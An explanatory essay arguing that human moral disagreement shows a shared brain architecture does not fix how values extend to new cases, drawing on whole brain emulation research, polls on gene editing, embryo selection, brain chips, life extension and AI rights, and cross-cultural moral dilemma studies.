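# Moral disagreement among humans who share a brain architecture

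## What is the argument from human disagreement?

Some writers argue from human disagreement that having a human brain does not settle how a mind will apply its values to a case it has never encountered. Human brains all share one general design, yet people disagree, often for life, about gene editing, life extension and copying a mind into a computer. The argument bears on a proposal to make powerful artificial intelligence safe by copying a human mind instead of designing a new one.

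Such a copy, called a whole brain emulation, is a computer model of one person's brain that is close enough to the original to think and act as that person would. Many writers call it an upload and call the process uploading.

### Emulation and the case for its safety

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Both match a system's outputs, but a simulation can use any means that work, while an emulation runs the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. They illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions on subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine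 the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The safety case applies this difference to values. Developers can test an AI they designed only in situations they think of, and must guess how it will behave elsewhere. An emulation contains the causes of a person's behaviour, so it should respond to a new situation as that person would. *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the Foresight Institute's report on a meeting of thirty researchers near Oxford, presents the idea of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, claims more cautiously that an emulation would be more likely to have motives like those of the original brain, whereas it is unclear whether many other kinds of advanced AI have goals at all,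 or which ones. People also have long experience of understanding human minds, which might help them notice trouble early.

The same profile lists reasons for doubt. Human motives might not survive in a digital environment so unlike the one that formed them, and humans can be selfish and cruel. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, took up the subject because he hoped emulation would reduce the risks of advanced AI. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he is less certain that it would, because AI is developing so quickly.

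Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the contacts between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, but Schons points out that they had to guess its wiring from an MRI scan.

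Work on flies has gone further. On 3 September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) reports that the map has over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, and warns readers not to mistake it for a digital copy of the fly. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, a wiring map falls short of a copy because it shows which neuron touches which and how often, but not how strong the signal is at a contact or how the contact changes with learning. Modellers fill the gap with assumptions, such as one firing threshold for every neuron in the brain.

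In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon's brain model chose among a few commands, such as "go forward" or "groom", and a virtual body that could already walk and groom carried them out, so a short script in place of the brain model would have produced much the same video. Eon's own technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as a work in progress. For a human brain, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the likely wait at "a few decades". Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date, with an error of 20 to 50 years.

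### What could fix how values extend

Two hypothetical siblings, Marta and Ivo, grew up in the same house. Both think theft is wrong, would go out of their way to help a stranger in trouble, and would trust each other with money. Their father is dying, and a clinic of the future offers to upload him. The scan will destroy his brain, as every present method of mapping synapses does. Marta wants to accept the offer, but Ivo is appalled by it.

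Nothing their parents taught them about stealing or kindness covers the clinic's offer. Each has had to apply old values to a case unlike the ones that formed them, which is called value extrapolation. Four things might determine the result.

- **Brain architecture** is the general plan that healthy human brains share: their regions, cell types, learning rules and innate drives. It is presumably why both siblings love their father and dread losing him.
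- **Individual parameters** are what differs from brain to brain within the plan, including the strengths of connections, which genes, chance and learning all affect. Marta may fear death more than Ivo does, or Ivo may feel disgust more readily.
- **Upbringing and culture** include the home that the siblings shared and much that they did not. Ivo may have joined a church at twenty, while Marta went to work in a hospital.
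- **Later reflection** is the revision of values by learning facts, hearing arguments and removing inconsistencies. Marta may once have agreed with Ivo and then argued herself out of it.

These overlap, because Marta's childhood affects her judgement today through traces in her brain, and those traces are individual parameters. Upbringing is therefore one of the causes of the parameters, and a sufficiently good copy of Marta's brain would include its effects. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo written with help from a language model, similarly argues that some of what a scan must capture might be inferred from the genome or from other people's brains, but that a vast amount comes from a lifetime of experience and can be learned only from the person's own connections.

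Reflection differs again because it happens over time and draws on whatever facts and arguments a brain happens to meet. It requires connections that change. Most demonstrations so far hold them fixed, and according to the memo, such a model should behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. A model of Ivo with fixed connections could refuse the clinic's offer but couldn't change his mind by reflecting on it.

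Distinguishing the four is still useful because they lead to different predictions about who will agree with whom. If architecture alone determined people's moral views, everyone who understood the clinic's offer would give the same answer. If upbringing and culture determined them, people from the same home and society would tend to agree, and disagreements would be between societies. If genes and chance played a large role, there would be disagreements within families. If reflection determined moral views, disagreement should shrink, or at least shift, as people learned more and thought longer.

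### The argument step by step

1. Healthy human brains share one architecture.
2. If that architecture alone fixed value extrapolation, people who knew the same relevant facts would extend their values to a new case in the same way.
3. People who know the same relevant facts often extend their values to new cases in different ways, and go on doing so.
4. So the shared architecture alone does not fix value extrapolation.
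5. So the fact that an emulation has a human brain architecture does not guarantee that it will extend its values as other people would.

A little notation shows how the steps fit together. Let *A* be the shared architecture, *x* the new case together with the relevant facts, and *p* everything else about the person that bears on the judgement, including whatever upbringing and past reflection have left behind. The person's verdict *V* is then some function of all three:

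*V* = *f*(*A*, *p*, *x*)

If architecture alone fixes value extrapolation, then *p* makes no difference and *V* = *f*(*A*, *x*). Marta and Ivo have the same *A*. If they also know the same facts, they have the same *x*, and their verdicts should match. Their verdicts differ, so *p* does make a difference.

The reasoning is valid, and one real pair like Marta and Ivo would be enough to establish step 4, provided that their disagreement lasted and did not just reflect their mood that day. But one pair would not show how often people disagree or by how much. Those are the quantities that matter for AI safety, and estimating them requires evidence about actual populations.

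Step 5 addresses an ambiguity in the safety case. The essay on the fly claims that a faithful emulation's behaviour would be "trustworthy by construction", meaning that a researcher can rely on the copy to do what the original would have done. A public deciding whether to give an emulation power over its affairs needs confidence that the copy will do what the public could accept. Suppose a health service asked an emulated Marta to write its policy on uploading the dying. She would probably permit it, and an emulated Ivo would probably forbid it, even if both copies were perfect and both originals were decent people.

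The argument from human disagreement is separate from the worries about selfishness and digital environments. Those worries concern a bad person or a mind that has changed under strain, and careful selection or better engineering might address them. Good people would still disagree, so the choice of whom to emulate would remain. The sceptical memo includes a practical version of the problem. If human values vary too much for one person's emulation to serve as a specimen of them, researchers would have to scan, and so destroy, more brains.

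### Where it can be attacked

Premise 3 requires disagreement about values, but much of what looks like disagreement about values may be disagreement about facts. Philosophers call a value terminal when a person wants something for its own sake, and instrumental when the person wants it as a means to something else. Marta wants her father uploaded because she wants him to go on living and believes that uploading would achieve this. Ivo may also want him to go on living, but believe that the scan would kill him and leave behind a program with his voice. Then they share a terminal value and disagree only about what the procedure does. But Ivo may instead think that a human life ought to end, and that it would be wrong to prolong his father's life this way even if the procedure worked. Then their terminal values differ, and no fact about the scan would resolve the disagreement.

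The two versions of Ivo look the same from outside because both say no. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask what he would say if he were sure that the upload really was his father. Even then, it is far from obvious that any experiment could establish that it was. Nobody has undergone the procedure, so nobody is fully informed about it. A defender of premise 3 has to work with people who are better informed than most, and the critic can always reply that they do not yet know enough. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, depends on much disagreement being resolved under those conditions.

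Other critics may doubt that human brains are as alike as premise 1 requires. The premise resembles the psychological unity of humankind, the thesis that all healthy people have the same basic mental machinery, and it may hold only roughly. In flies, the brain plan differs between the sexes. IlSoftware.it reports that a comparison of the new male map with an earlier female one found 262 cell types that only one sex has, and another 114 that both have but with different connections. For humans, the memo's author cites a variant of one enzyme, COMT, that differs by a single amino acid and measurably affects cognitive style. Single-gene findings like this have often failed to replicate, so the example is weak, but the point it is meant to support is clear. If Marta and Ivo differ in their learning rules or innate drives, their quarrel does not show what one shared architecture leaves open, because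 they never had quite the same architecture.

A defender could answer by classifying every such difference as a difference in individual parameters. This saves premise 1 but makes the argument trivial, because "architecture" then means whatever all healthy brains have in common, and what people have in common can't explain how they differ. The argument is substantial only if its defenders distinguish architecture from parameters beforehand, using criteria that don't depend on who agrees with whom.

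Finally, a reader who accepts every premise can still overstate the conclusion. Even if architecture alone does not determine moral views, it could still account for most of them. Marta and Ivo disagree about the upload, but both assume that their father's wishes matter, that he should not suffer, and that the choice is grave. A mind with a quite different design might care about none of this. Compared with the whole range of possible minds, the siblings' positions could be close together, and an emulation of either might be far safer than an AI whose values nobody can identify. Whether their remaining differences are small enough to be safe depends on how much power the emulation holds and how far it pushes its own answer.

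The argument also doesn't show that an emulation of Marta would fail to extend values as she does. A faithful copy would include her parameters as well as the shared architecture, so the argument doesn't weaken that version of the safety case. It has more force against an emulation of no particular person, which may be the first kind built. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains to get enough, and therefore expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any one person's memories and personality. Such an emulation would have a human architecture with parameters from many sources, and nobody could predict whether it would side with Marta or Ivo.

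## How far do people disagree about new technologies and transhumanist options?

Opinion polls show roughly how many people disagree as Marta and Ivo do, though most cover only Americans. They also cover the transhumanist options (proposed ways of changing human nature, such as enhancement, radical life extension and uploading) unevenly. Pollsters have asked large representative samples about gene editing, brain implants and longer lives, but researchers studying attitudes to uploading have relied mainly on online volunteers.

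Most respondents knew little about these technologies before a pollster described them. In 2013, 54 per cent of Americans had heard nothing about treatments that might let people live decades longer, and in 2021 only 5 per cent had heard a lot about brain chips for healthy people. Their answers therefore depend heavily on the description, and two polls that seem to conflict may have asked about different things.

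### Editing embryos and choosing among them

Gene editing of an embryo alters its DNA, and the resulting child can pass the alteration on. In spring 2018 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 2,537 US adults which uses of gene editing on unborn babies were appropriate. Pew's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* reports that 72 per cent approved of treating a serious disease that the baby would have at birth. The Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity, adds that 60 per cent approved of lowering the risk of a serious disease later in life and 80 per cent rejected editing to raise intelligence. Of these three uses, lowering the risk of later disease divided respondents most evenly.

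Pew returned to that case in November 2021 with a different question. Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *AI and Human Enhancement*, surveyed 10,260 adults and asked a random portion of them whether widespread editing to greatly reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be good or bad for society. Some 39 per cent were not sure, and TechNewsLit (2022) reports that 30 per cent answered good and 30 per cent bad. Because Pew had asked in 2018 about an appropriate use of medicine, and now asked about a society in which the practice was common, the lower support does not show that half the earlier supporters had changed their minds.

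Pew surveyed 20 publics between October 2019 and March 2020, and a median of 63 per cent called gene-editing research a misuse of technology, according to ISAAA's *Biotech Research Perceived With Caution Globally* (2020). That figure does not show opposition to every use, since Christianity Today (2020) reports that most people across those countries were open to editing that would treat disease in babies. India was the most favourable to the research, with 56 per cent calling it appropriate, according to Courthouse News. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, attacked the survey in *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies*, warning that confusion about what people will accept "serves no one in the long run".

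In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which joins egg and sperm outside the body, and reads each embryo's genome. It adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, an estimate of the chance of a disease or trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, and its DNA is not changed. In 2023 researchers asked more than 1,400 US adults about this. Harvard Medical School reports that 72 per cent approved in general, 17 per cent were ambivalent and 11 per cent disapproved. Approval was 77 per cent for screening for physical illness and 72 per cent for psychiatric illness, but only 36 per cent for behavioural traits.

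A second part of the research suggests that people held those opinions lightly. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that when respondents read a list of possible concerns before answering, approval fell by 28 percentage points and uncertainty rose by 24. Most of the lost support therefore turned into uncertainty rather than opposition. This helps explain why opinion appears much more hostile in a newer poll. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2025), a conservative think tank that favours regulation, found with the polling firm YouGov that four in five voters had at least some concerns about embryo screening. People can approve of a practice and still have concerns about it, so a sponsor can get a more negative result by asking about the concerns.

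The most careful of the recent studies also casts doubt on whether people's stated principles guide their choices. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026) divided 1,467 Americans into two groups. They asked people in one group whether they would test embryos at all. According to the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos*, 79 per cent would test for heart disease, 65 per cent for low IQ, 58 per cent for antisocial behaviour and 55 per cent for vision impairment. The other group saw test results for pairs of embryos and had to pick one from each pair. A raised chance of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be picked, antisocial behaviour 36 points, low IQ 32 and vision impairment only 19. The pattern was similar among 623 adults in China.

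So people who hesitated to look for low IQ would probably have acted on the information if they had received it. The choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios made genetic prediction of behaviour look much more accurate than it is. Even so, a researcher studying how Americans extend their values to embryo selection would get different answers depending on whether the questions asked for a policy or offered a choice.

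### What people permit and what they want for themselves

A person may think others should be free to have a treatment without wanting it herself, while her neighbour may want it badly. They may still agree completely about what is right, so their different desires would be little evidence that people extend their moral values differently.

The comparison uses three surveys. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer et al., 2023) reports a January 2022 survey of a nationally representative American internet panel, which had 6,823 respondents according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence*. The survey asked about screening or editing embryos to improve a child's prospects of entering a selective college. Respondents were to assume that each service would raise the odds of attending a top-100 college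 only from 3 to 5 per cent, according to Medical Xpress' *US survey finds high interest in polygenic screening, genetic editing of embryos* (2023). Pew's 2021 survey covered chips that would let healthy people process information faster and more accurately. Its survey on ageing, which reached 2,012 people in March and April 2013 according to Nature World News (2013), described treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. The table also draws on Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* and *Living to 120 and Beyond*.

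| Option | View of the practice | Own wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection by genetic score (Meyer) | 58% have no moral objection | 43% would be willing to use it |
| Embryo editing (Meyer) | 41% have no moral objection | 28% to about a third would probably use it |
| Brain chip for faster thinking (Pew Research Center) | 13% good for society, 56% bad | 20% would want it, 78% would not |
| Living to 120 or beyond (Pew Research Center) | 41% good for society, 51% bad | 38% would want it, 56% would not |

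The embryo figures come from the Progress Educational Trust, except the lower editing figure, which comes from MIT Technology Review (2023) and is conditional on the procedure being safe. In both rows, more people have no moral objection than would use the procedure.

The gap between what people want for themselves and what they would allow is clearest for life extension, because Pew also asked who should have access. Some 79 per cent agreed that the treatments should be available to everyone who wanted them. Since 56 per cent did not want them personally, at least 35 per cent must have held both opinions. Respondents also misjudged each other, as 68 per cent thought that most people would want the treatments. A poll that recorded only what people wanted for themselves would greatly exaggerate disagreement about what to allow.

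Part of the reluctance to live to 120 also seems to rest on beliefs about what such a life would be like. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) found that the preference for much longer lives grew by an order of magnitude when the question guaranteed good health. The guarantee changes the facts of the case but not the respondent's values, so those who switched had probably been objecting to frailty rather than to a longer life. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) similarly reports that 64 per cent of 1,000 US adults would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed freedom from physical and mental decline.

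But the promise of good health does not persuade everyone. In 2013, 58 per cent of Americans called the treatments "fundamentally unnatural", an objection that might remain even if health were guaranteed. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on an advocacy site, reports a YouGov poll of about 1,200 people in which respondents were not promised good health. Of these, 19 per cent wanted to live forever, 42 per cent wanted longer than a normal lifespan but not forever, and 23 per cent wanted no more than a normal lifespan. When the Pew Research Center asked 8,750 adults in September 2025 how long they would like to live, the average answer was 91, and 29 per cent hoped to reach 100. McKeever's respondents also disagreed about whether lives beyond 150 years would benefit society. 41 per cent thought they would and a quarter did not.

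### Uploading and the moral status of AI

Nobody seems to have asked a representative national sample about uploading, so there is no good estimate of how many people would side with Marta. The main evidence comes from the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues, who study why some people condemn uploading more strongly than others. Their first set of studies, published in 2018, had 952 participants. A later one had 1,007, recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Those 1,007 also answered 12 moral dilemmas and completed tests of personality and disgust (PsyPost, 2021). The results are more about why people approve than how many do, so they appear with the other predictors below.

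Polls on whether an AI could matter morally are better. The most useful for this argument, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. It asked how people should treat an AI that the respondent was confident had such experience.

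That wording removes one large factual question, whether the machine feels anything, but respondents still disagreed. Among the public, 49 per cent supported rights to such things as energy and maintenance, compared with 35 per cent of the researchers. Both groups were divided over whether the welfare of such a system deserves protection for its own sake. They gave least support to autonomy and to civil and political rights, though strong majorities in both groups thought that such an AI should be held responsible for its actions and treat others well.

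People also disagreed about whether to create these systems. Among the public, 41 per cent thought that developers should never choose to build them and 31 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, the figures were 17 and 59 per cent. Some of this disagreement will be about danger, because 59 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of researchers thought an AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than one without. The question about building therefore leaves important facts open, such as how dangerous these systems would be, even though the questions about treatment settle the central fact.

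Other pollsters get very different totals. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66 per cent support for banning the development of sentient AI in the 2024 wave of a survey series on AI and sentience, whereas only 31 per cent of Dreksler's public sample backed an outright government ban. One reason is that Pauketat and her colleagues leave out respondents with no opinion when they calculate agreement. An earlier wave, in 2023, found 38 per cent in favour of legal rights for sentient AI. But when pollsters asked 2,585 people in June 2026 whether AI should always be a tool under human control or advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights, 77 per cent chose the tool and 11 per cent chose rights, according to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026). That question did not ask respondents to suppose that the AI could feel, and many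 who chose the tool may have assumed that it couldn't. In the 2024 wave, 17 per cent of adults believed that sentient AI already existed and 45 per cent believed that it did not.

Pauketat and her colleagues also put their questions to a Prolific sample and got different answers on 82 per cent of the items. Support for the ban was 57 per cent in that sample. The volunteers were more educated, more liberal and less religious than the national sample, and controlling for demographic differences did not remove the gap. Awad's and Laakasuo's teams also used Prolific. Their comparisons between people or between questions may well be valid, but their averages are not reliable estimates of a country's views.

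### What predicts the answers

Religious commitment is among the clearest predictors of views on these technologies. When Pew asked Americans about brain chips, 68 per cent of the highly committed thought that widespread use would be bad for society and 7 per cent thought it would be good, compared with 44 and 20 per cent of those low in commitment. Among the highly committed, 81 per cent also said the chips meddle with nature and cross a line, rather than being no different from other efforts at self-improvement. The least committed split 50 to 49 on that question.

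If the more and less religious groups were the same size, a gap of 81 to 50 per cent would account for only about a tenth of the variation in their answers. The even split among the less religious matters as much as the gap, because religion can't explain it. Sex makes a smaller difference, with 61 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men saying the chips would be bad for society. Familiarity makes very little difference, since 55 per cent of people who had heard at least something about the chips called them a bad idea, almost the same as in the whole sample.

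For gene editing of babies, Pew found similar patterns by religion, sex and familiarity, and Christianity Today reports that the religious gap was larger in the United States than in any other country surveyed. Laakasuo's group similarly found that religious Americans approved less of mind uploading, but religiosity made no such difference in a more secular Finnish sample. Religion's influence on these answers evidently depends on the society.

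Disgust sensitivity and knowledge of science fiction better predict opinions about uploading. In the 2018 studies, people who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more, as did older people. Knowledge of science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who feared death, and people who condemned suicide, were also more accepting, which suggests that they saw uploading as a way to avoid death. This counts against the assumption that opponents see uploading as a kind of suicide. In the later study, people who would sacrifice one person for the greater good approved more, as did those high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends.

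Democrats and Republicans disagree more about who should be in charge than about what is acceptable. If brain chips became widespread, 64 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners would worry more that the government would regulate them too little, while 62 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners would worry more that it would regulate them too much. In the June 2026 poll, support for legal rights for AI was the same on both sides, at 11 per cent. Age mattered more, with 21 per cent of respondents under 30 favouring eventual rights.

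GMA News reports that religion, sex and education seemed to play no significant part in people's views on life extension, but in Pew's own breakdown, 43 per cent of men and 34 per cent of women wanted the treatments. Among both Black and Hispanic Americans, 46 per cent wanted them, compared with 34 per cent of white Americans. Adults under 50 were eight percentage points more likely to want them than older adults.

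None of these traits comes close to sorting people into two camps. The polls show much more disagreement within one country than we would expect if a common culture were enough to determine how people extend their values to new technologies. But polls can't show whether a religious person's answer came from a church, a childhood or a temperament that drew her to the church, so they leave open how much of the remaining disagreement is due to genes, upbringing or chance.

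### Do first reactions last?

The argument from human disagreement depends on disagreement that lasts, but a single poll records people's views at only one time. The 2022 survey on embryo selection collected brief answers about a complex technology, which its researchers concede are no substitute for considered judgements, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Two older disputes about embryos and pregnancy show that first reactions can last or fade.

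IVF once seemed as strange as brain chips do now. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans opposed it. By 1978, when the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England, more than 60 per cent were in favour. Both figures appear in Catholic News Agency's *Surprising number of Americans would screen embryos for intellectual aptitude, survey says*. Nine years is a short time for younger people to replace older ones, so many individuals probably changed their minds, though the two polls may have worded their questions differently. In a 2024 Gallup poll, about four in five Americans called IVF morally acceptable and about one in ten called it wrong. Support extends well beyond America. Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (2020) reports that most people in a 20-public survey approved of research into new technologies to help women get pregnant.

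Abortion, by contrast, has remained contested. In 1975 about a fifth of Americans told Gallup that it should be legal in all circumstances, about another fifth said it should be illegal in all, and just over half chose something in between. Fifty years later, about half still choose the middle answer. Among the rest, opinion has moved towards legality, but a substantial minority still regards abortion as morally wrong. The totals have been stable, but Republicans and Democrats answered much alike in the 1970s and are now far apart, so some people have changed either their opinion of abortion or their party.

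A likely explanation for the contrast is that experience could settle many of the early worries about IVF, such as whether the children would be healthy and whether their parents would love them. People already thought that infertile couples should be able to have children, and they learned that IVF served this value. If so, much of the early opposition was instrumental, and a pollster who took it for a settled value in 1969 would have been wrong within a decade. But people may also have got used to IVF without learning anything that bore on their objection. In that case, exposure changed their values without new information or argument, and the history gives less reason to hope that people will agree once they are better informed.

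No comparable observation is available for abortion. Opponents and supporters can agree on every medical fact about a fetus and still disagree about whether it has a right to life. The dispute is therefore much better evidence of lasting differences in values, though a person's answer may partly reflect political loyalty here too.

Opposition to IVF has faded, but the dispute over embryos continues because the procedure commonly creates more embryos than the parents use. In a 2024 Gallup poll, about half of Americans said destroying the spare embryos was morally acceptable, and more than four in ten said it was wrong. Millions of people evidently accept IVF but object to something clinics routinely do as part of it.

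Some of the newer disagreements look like the early dispute about IVF, which mostly faded, and others look like the dispute about abortion, which has persisted. A parent who fears that gene editing will injure her child could learn that it is safe. The high share of unsure answers also suggests that many people have no settled view yet, as does how easily a list of concerns changed opinion on embryo selection. But if someone thinks that an AI's suffering would not matter even if it were real, no experiment could show that she is wrong. Disagreement about uploading could resemble either dispute. If Ivo met uploads every day, he might stop objecting to the clinic, as most people stopped objecting to IVF, and still not believe that the upload was his father.

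Repeated polls have so far found no sign that people are becoming more accepting of these technologies. Two-thirds of Americans did not want a brain chip in 2016, and 78 per cent did not in 2021, when Pew asked a similar but not identical question. Support for banning sentient AI rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. But these are opinions about things almost nobody has encountered, much like opinions of IVF in 1969. American parents can already buy polygenic embryo screening, and the children born after it may change people's opinions of it.

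## Does culture shape how people judge unfamiliar cases?

Most polls on brain chips and embryo editing cover a single country, so they can't show how Marta and Ivo would have judged the clinic's offer had they grown up in Japan or on a Fijian island. Psychologists who compare cultures have mostly used invented dilemmas in which somebody will die whatever happens. Hardly any respondents have faced such a choice, but they can all apply familiar values to it, such as not killing people and saving as many as possible. When reading these studies, it helps to separate which option people prefer from how strongly they prefer it. People in two countries may all prefer saving five lives to saving one, but those in one country may care much more about the numbers.

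### Driverless cars and runaway trolleys

The largest comparison used an online game about driverless cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked players whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the victims, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Players saw 13 scenarios per session, and made 39.61 million decisions across 233 countries and territories.

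The software varied these factors systematically, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, which means they chose the young roughly three times in four when a scenario set a young group against an old one. Some players who sacrificed the young will have had another reason, such as that the young people were crossing illegally, but players were still far from unanimous about one of the strongest preferences in the game.

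The researchers calculated nine preference scores for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and grouped countries with similar scores into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Eastern players had a much weaker preference for saving the young, and Southern players had a stronger one. Southern players also gave less weight to saving humans rather than pets, and more to saving women and fit people. All three clusters gave nearly the same weight to sparing people who crossed legally.

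These clusters can exaggerate the differences between countries. Before grouping the countries, the researchers standardised the scores, measuring each country's distance from the average in units of the usual spread between countries. This puts all nine factors on one scale, but a wide gap on that scale may reflect a small difference in what people chose. A clustering program also returns groups even when countries differ only gradually. The clusters do resemble a cultural map that other researchers had drawn from different data, which makes them more convincing. They also reappeared among players who relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably did not produce them.

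The study only partly shows how much people within a country disagreed. In it, 492,921 players reported their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference, and each had at most a small effect on its strength. But the researchers pooled these players worldwide, and two players who match on all six traits can still choose differently.

The same website had a "classic" mode with the trolley problem, a much older dilemma. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions. In each, a runaway railway wagon will kill five people unless someone acts.

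- In **Switch**, a man can divert the wagon onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The death is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty.
- In **Loop**, the side track leads back to the five, and the wagon stops only because it hits the one person. His death is the means of saving them.
- In **Footbridge**, the man must push a large person off a bridge so that his body slows the wagon. Here too the death is the means, and the man also has to use his own strength against the victim.

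Averaged over countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, and Awad and colleagues think that basic cognitive processes explain it better than cultural norms do. The percentages varied considerably between countries, and Americans were much more willing to sacrifice someone than Chinese or Japanese players. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese were among the least willing in the East, so earlier studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

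In the average country, 51 per cent of players approve of the action in Footbridge, which is an almost even split. Even if national approval rates were spread evenly between 30 and 70 per cent, which would be a large cultural difference, a person's country would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers, because every country would have many people on both sides. Some of the remaining variation is presumably noise, since each player answered each dilemma once and might have answered differently the next day.

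The study's participants were not typical citizens. Among the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey afterwards, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32, and 73 per cent had been to college. If people like this differ less from country to country than their compatriots do, the study understates cultural differences. It could also show differences that don't exist if the site reached a narrow elite in some countries and a wider public in others.

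In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) later repeated American experiments in laboratories around the world, rather than relying on a popular website. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice someone in Switch than in Footbridge. Bago and colleagues found that people in every cultural cluster were less willing when the sacrifice involved physical force against the victim. In the American experiments, force had mattered more when the death was the means of saving the others than when it was a side effect. Bago's team confirmed this in Western countries, but their evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish whether people there reason differently.

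Moral judgments do not divide simply between industrial and small-scale societies. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for the greater good. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in trolley problems among a farming population in Nicaragua.

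### Whether an accident is an excuse

People in industrial societies judge deliberate harm much more severely than accidental harm, and many psychologists assumed this was true everywhere. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale communities, including hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. Participants heard short stories in which someone struck another person, stole a bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. In some versions, the character acted either deliberately or by accident. In others, the character had either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it.

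Overall, intent or motive made the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale about five times as high. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. There was no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The effect also varied by offence, with intent multiplying the odds by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo.

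In another set of stories, one man always hit another, but his excuse varied. People in virtually every society largely forgave him if he was defending himself, or if the other man was blocking the way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles were much more lenient if he was insane or had made an honest mistake, but people on Yasawa made no allowance for either. People in every society refused to judge him more leniently for sincerely believing that hitting weak people was a good way to toughen them. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people almost everywhere treat at least some moral questions as having a right answer. If so, Marta and Ivo may each think the other is mistaken, not just different, whatever culture they come from.

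The researchers' statistical model also separates differences between societies from differences between individuals in the same society. The figures below are variances on the model's own scale, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

| What varies | Stories about intent | Stories about excuses |
|---|---|---|
| How harsh a society is overall | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| How harsh an individual is compared with others in the same society | 0.81 | 1.60 |
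| How a society rates particular offences or excuses | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| How much weight a society gives to intent | 0.26 | not estimated |

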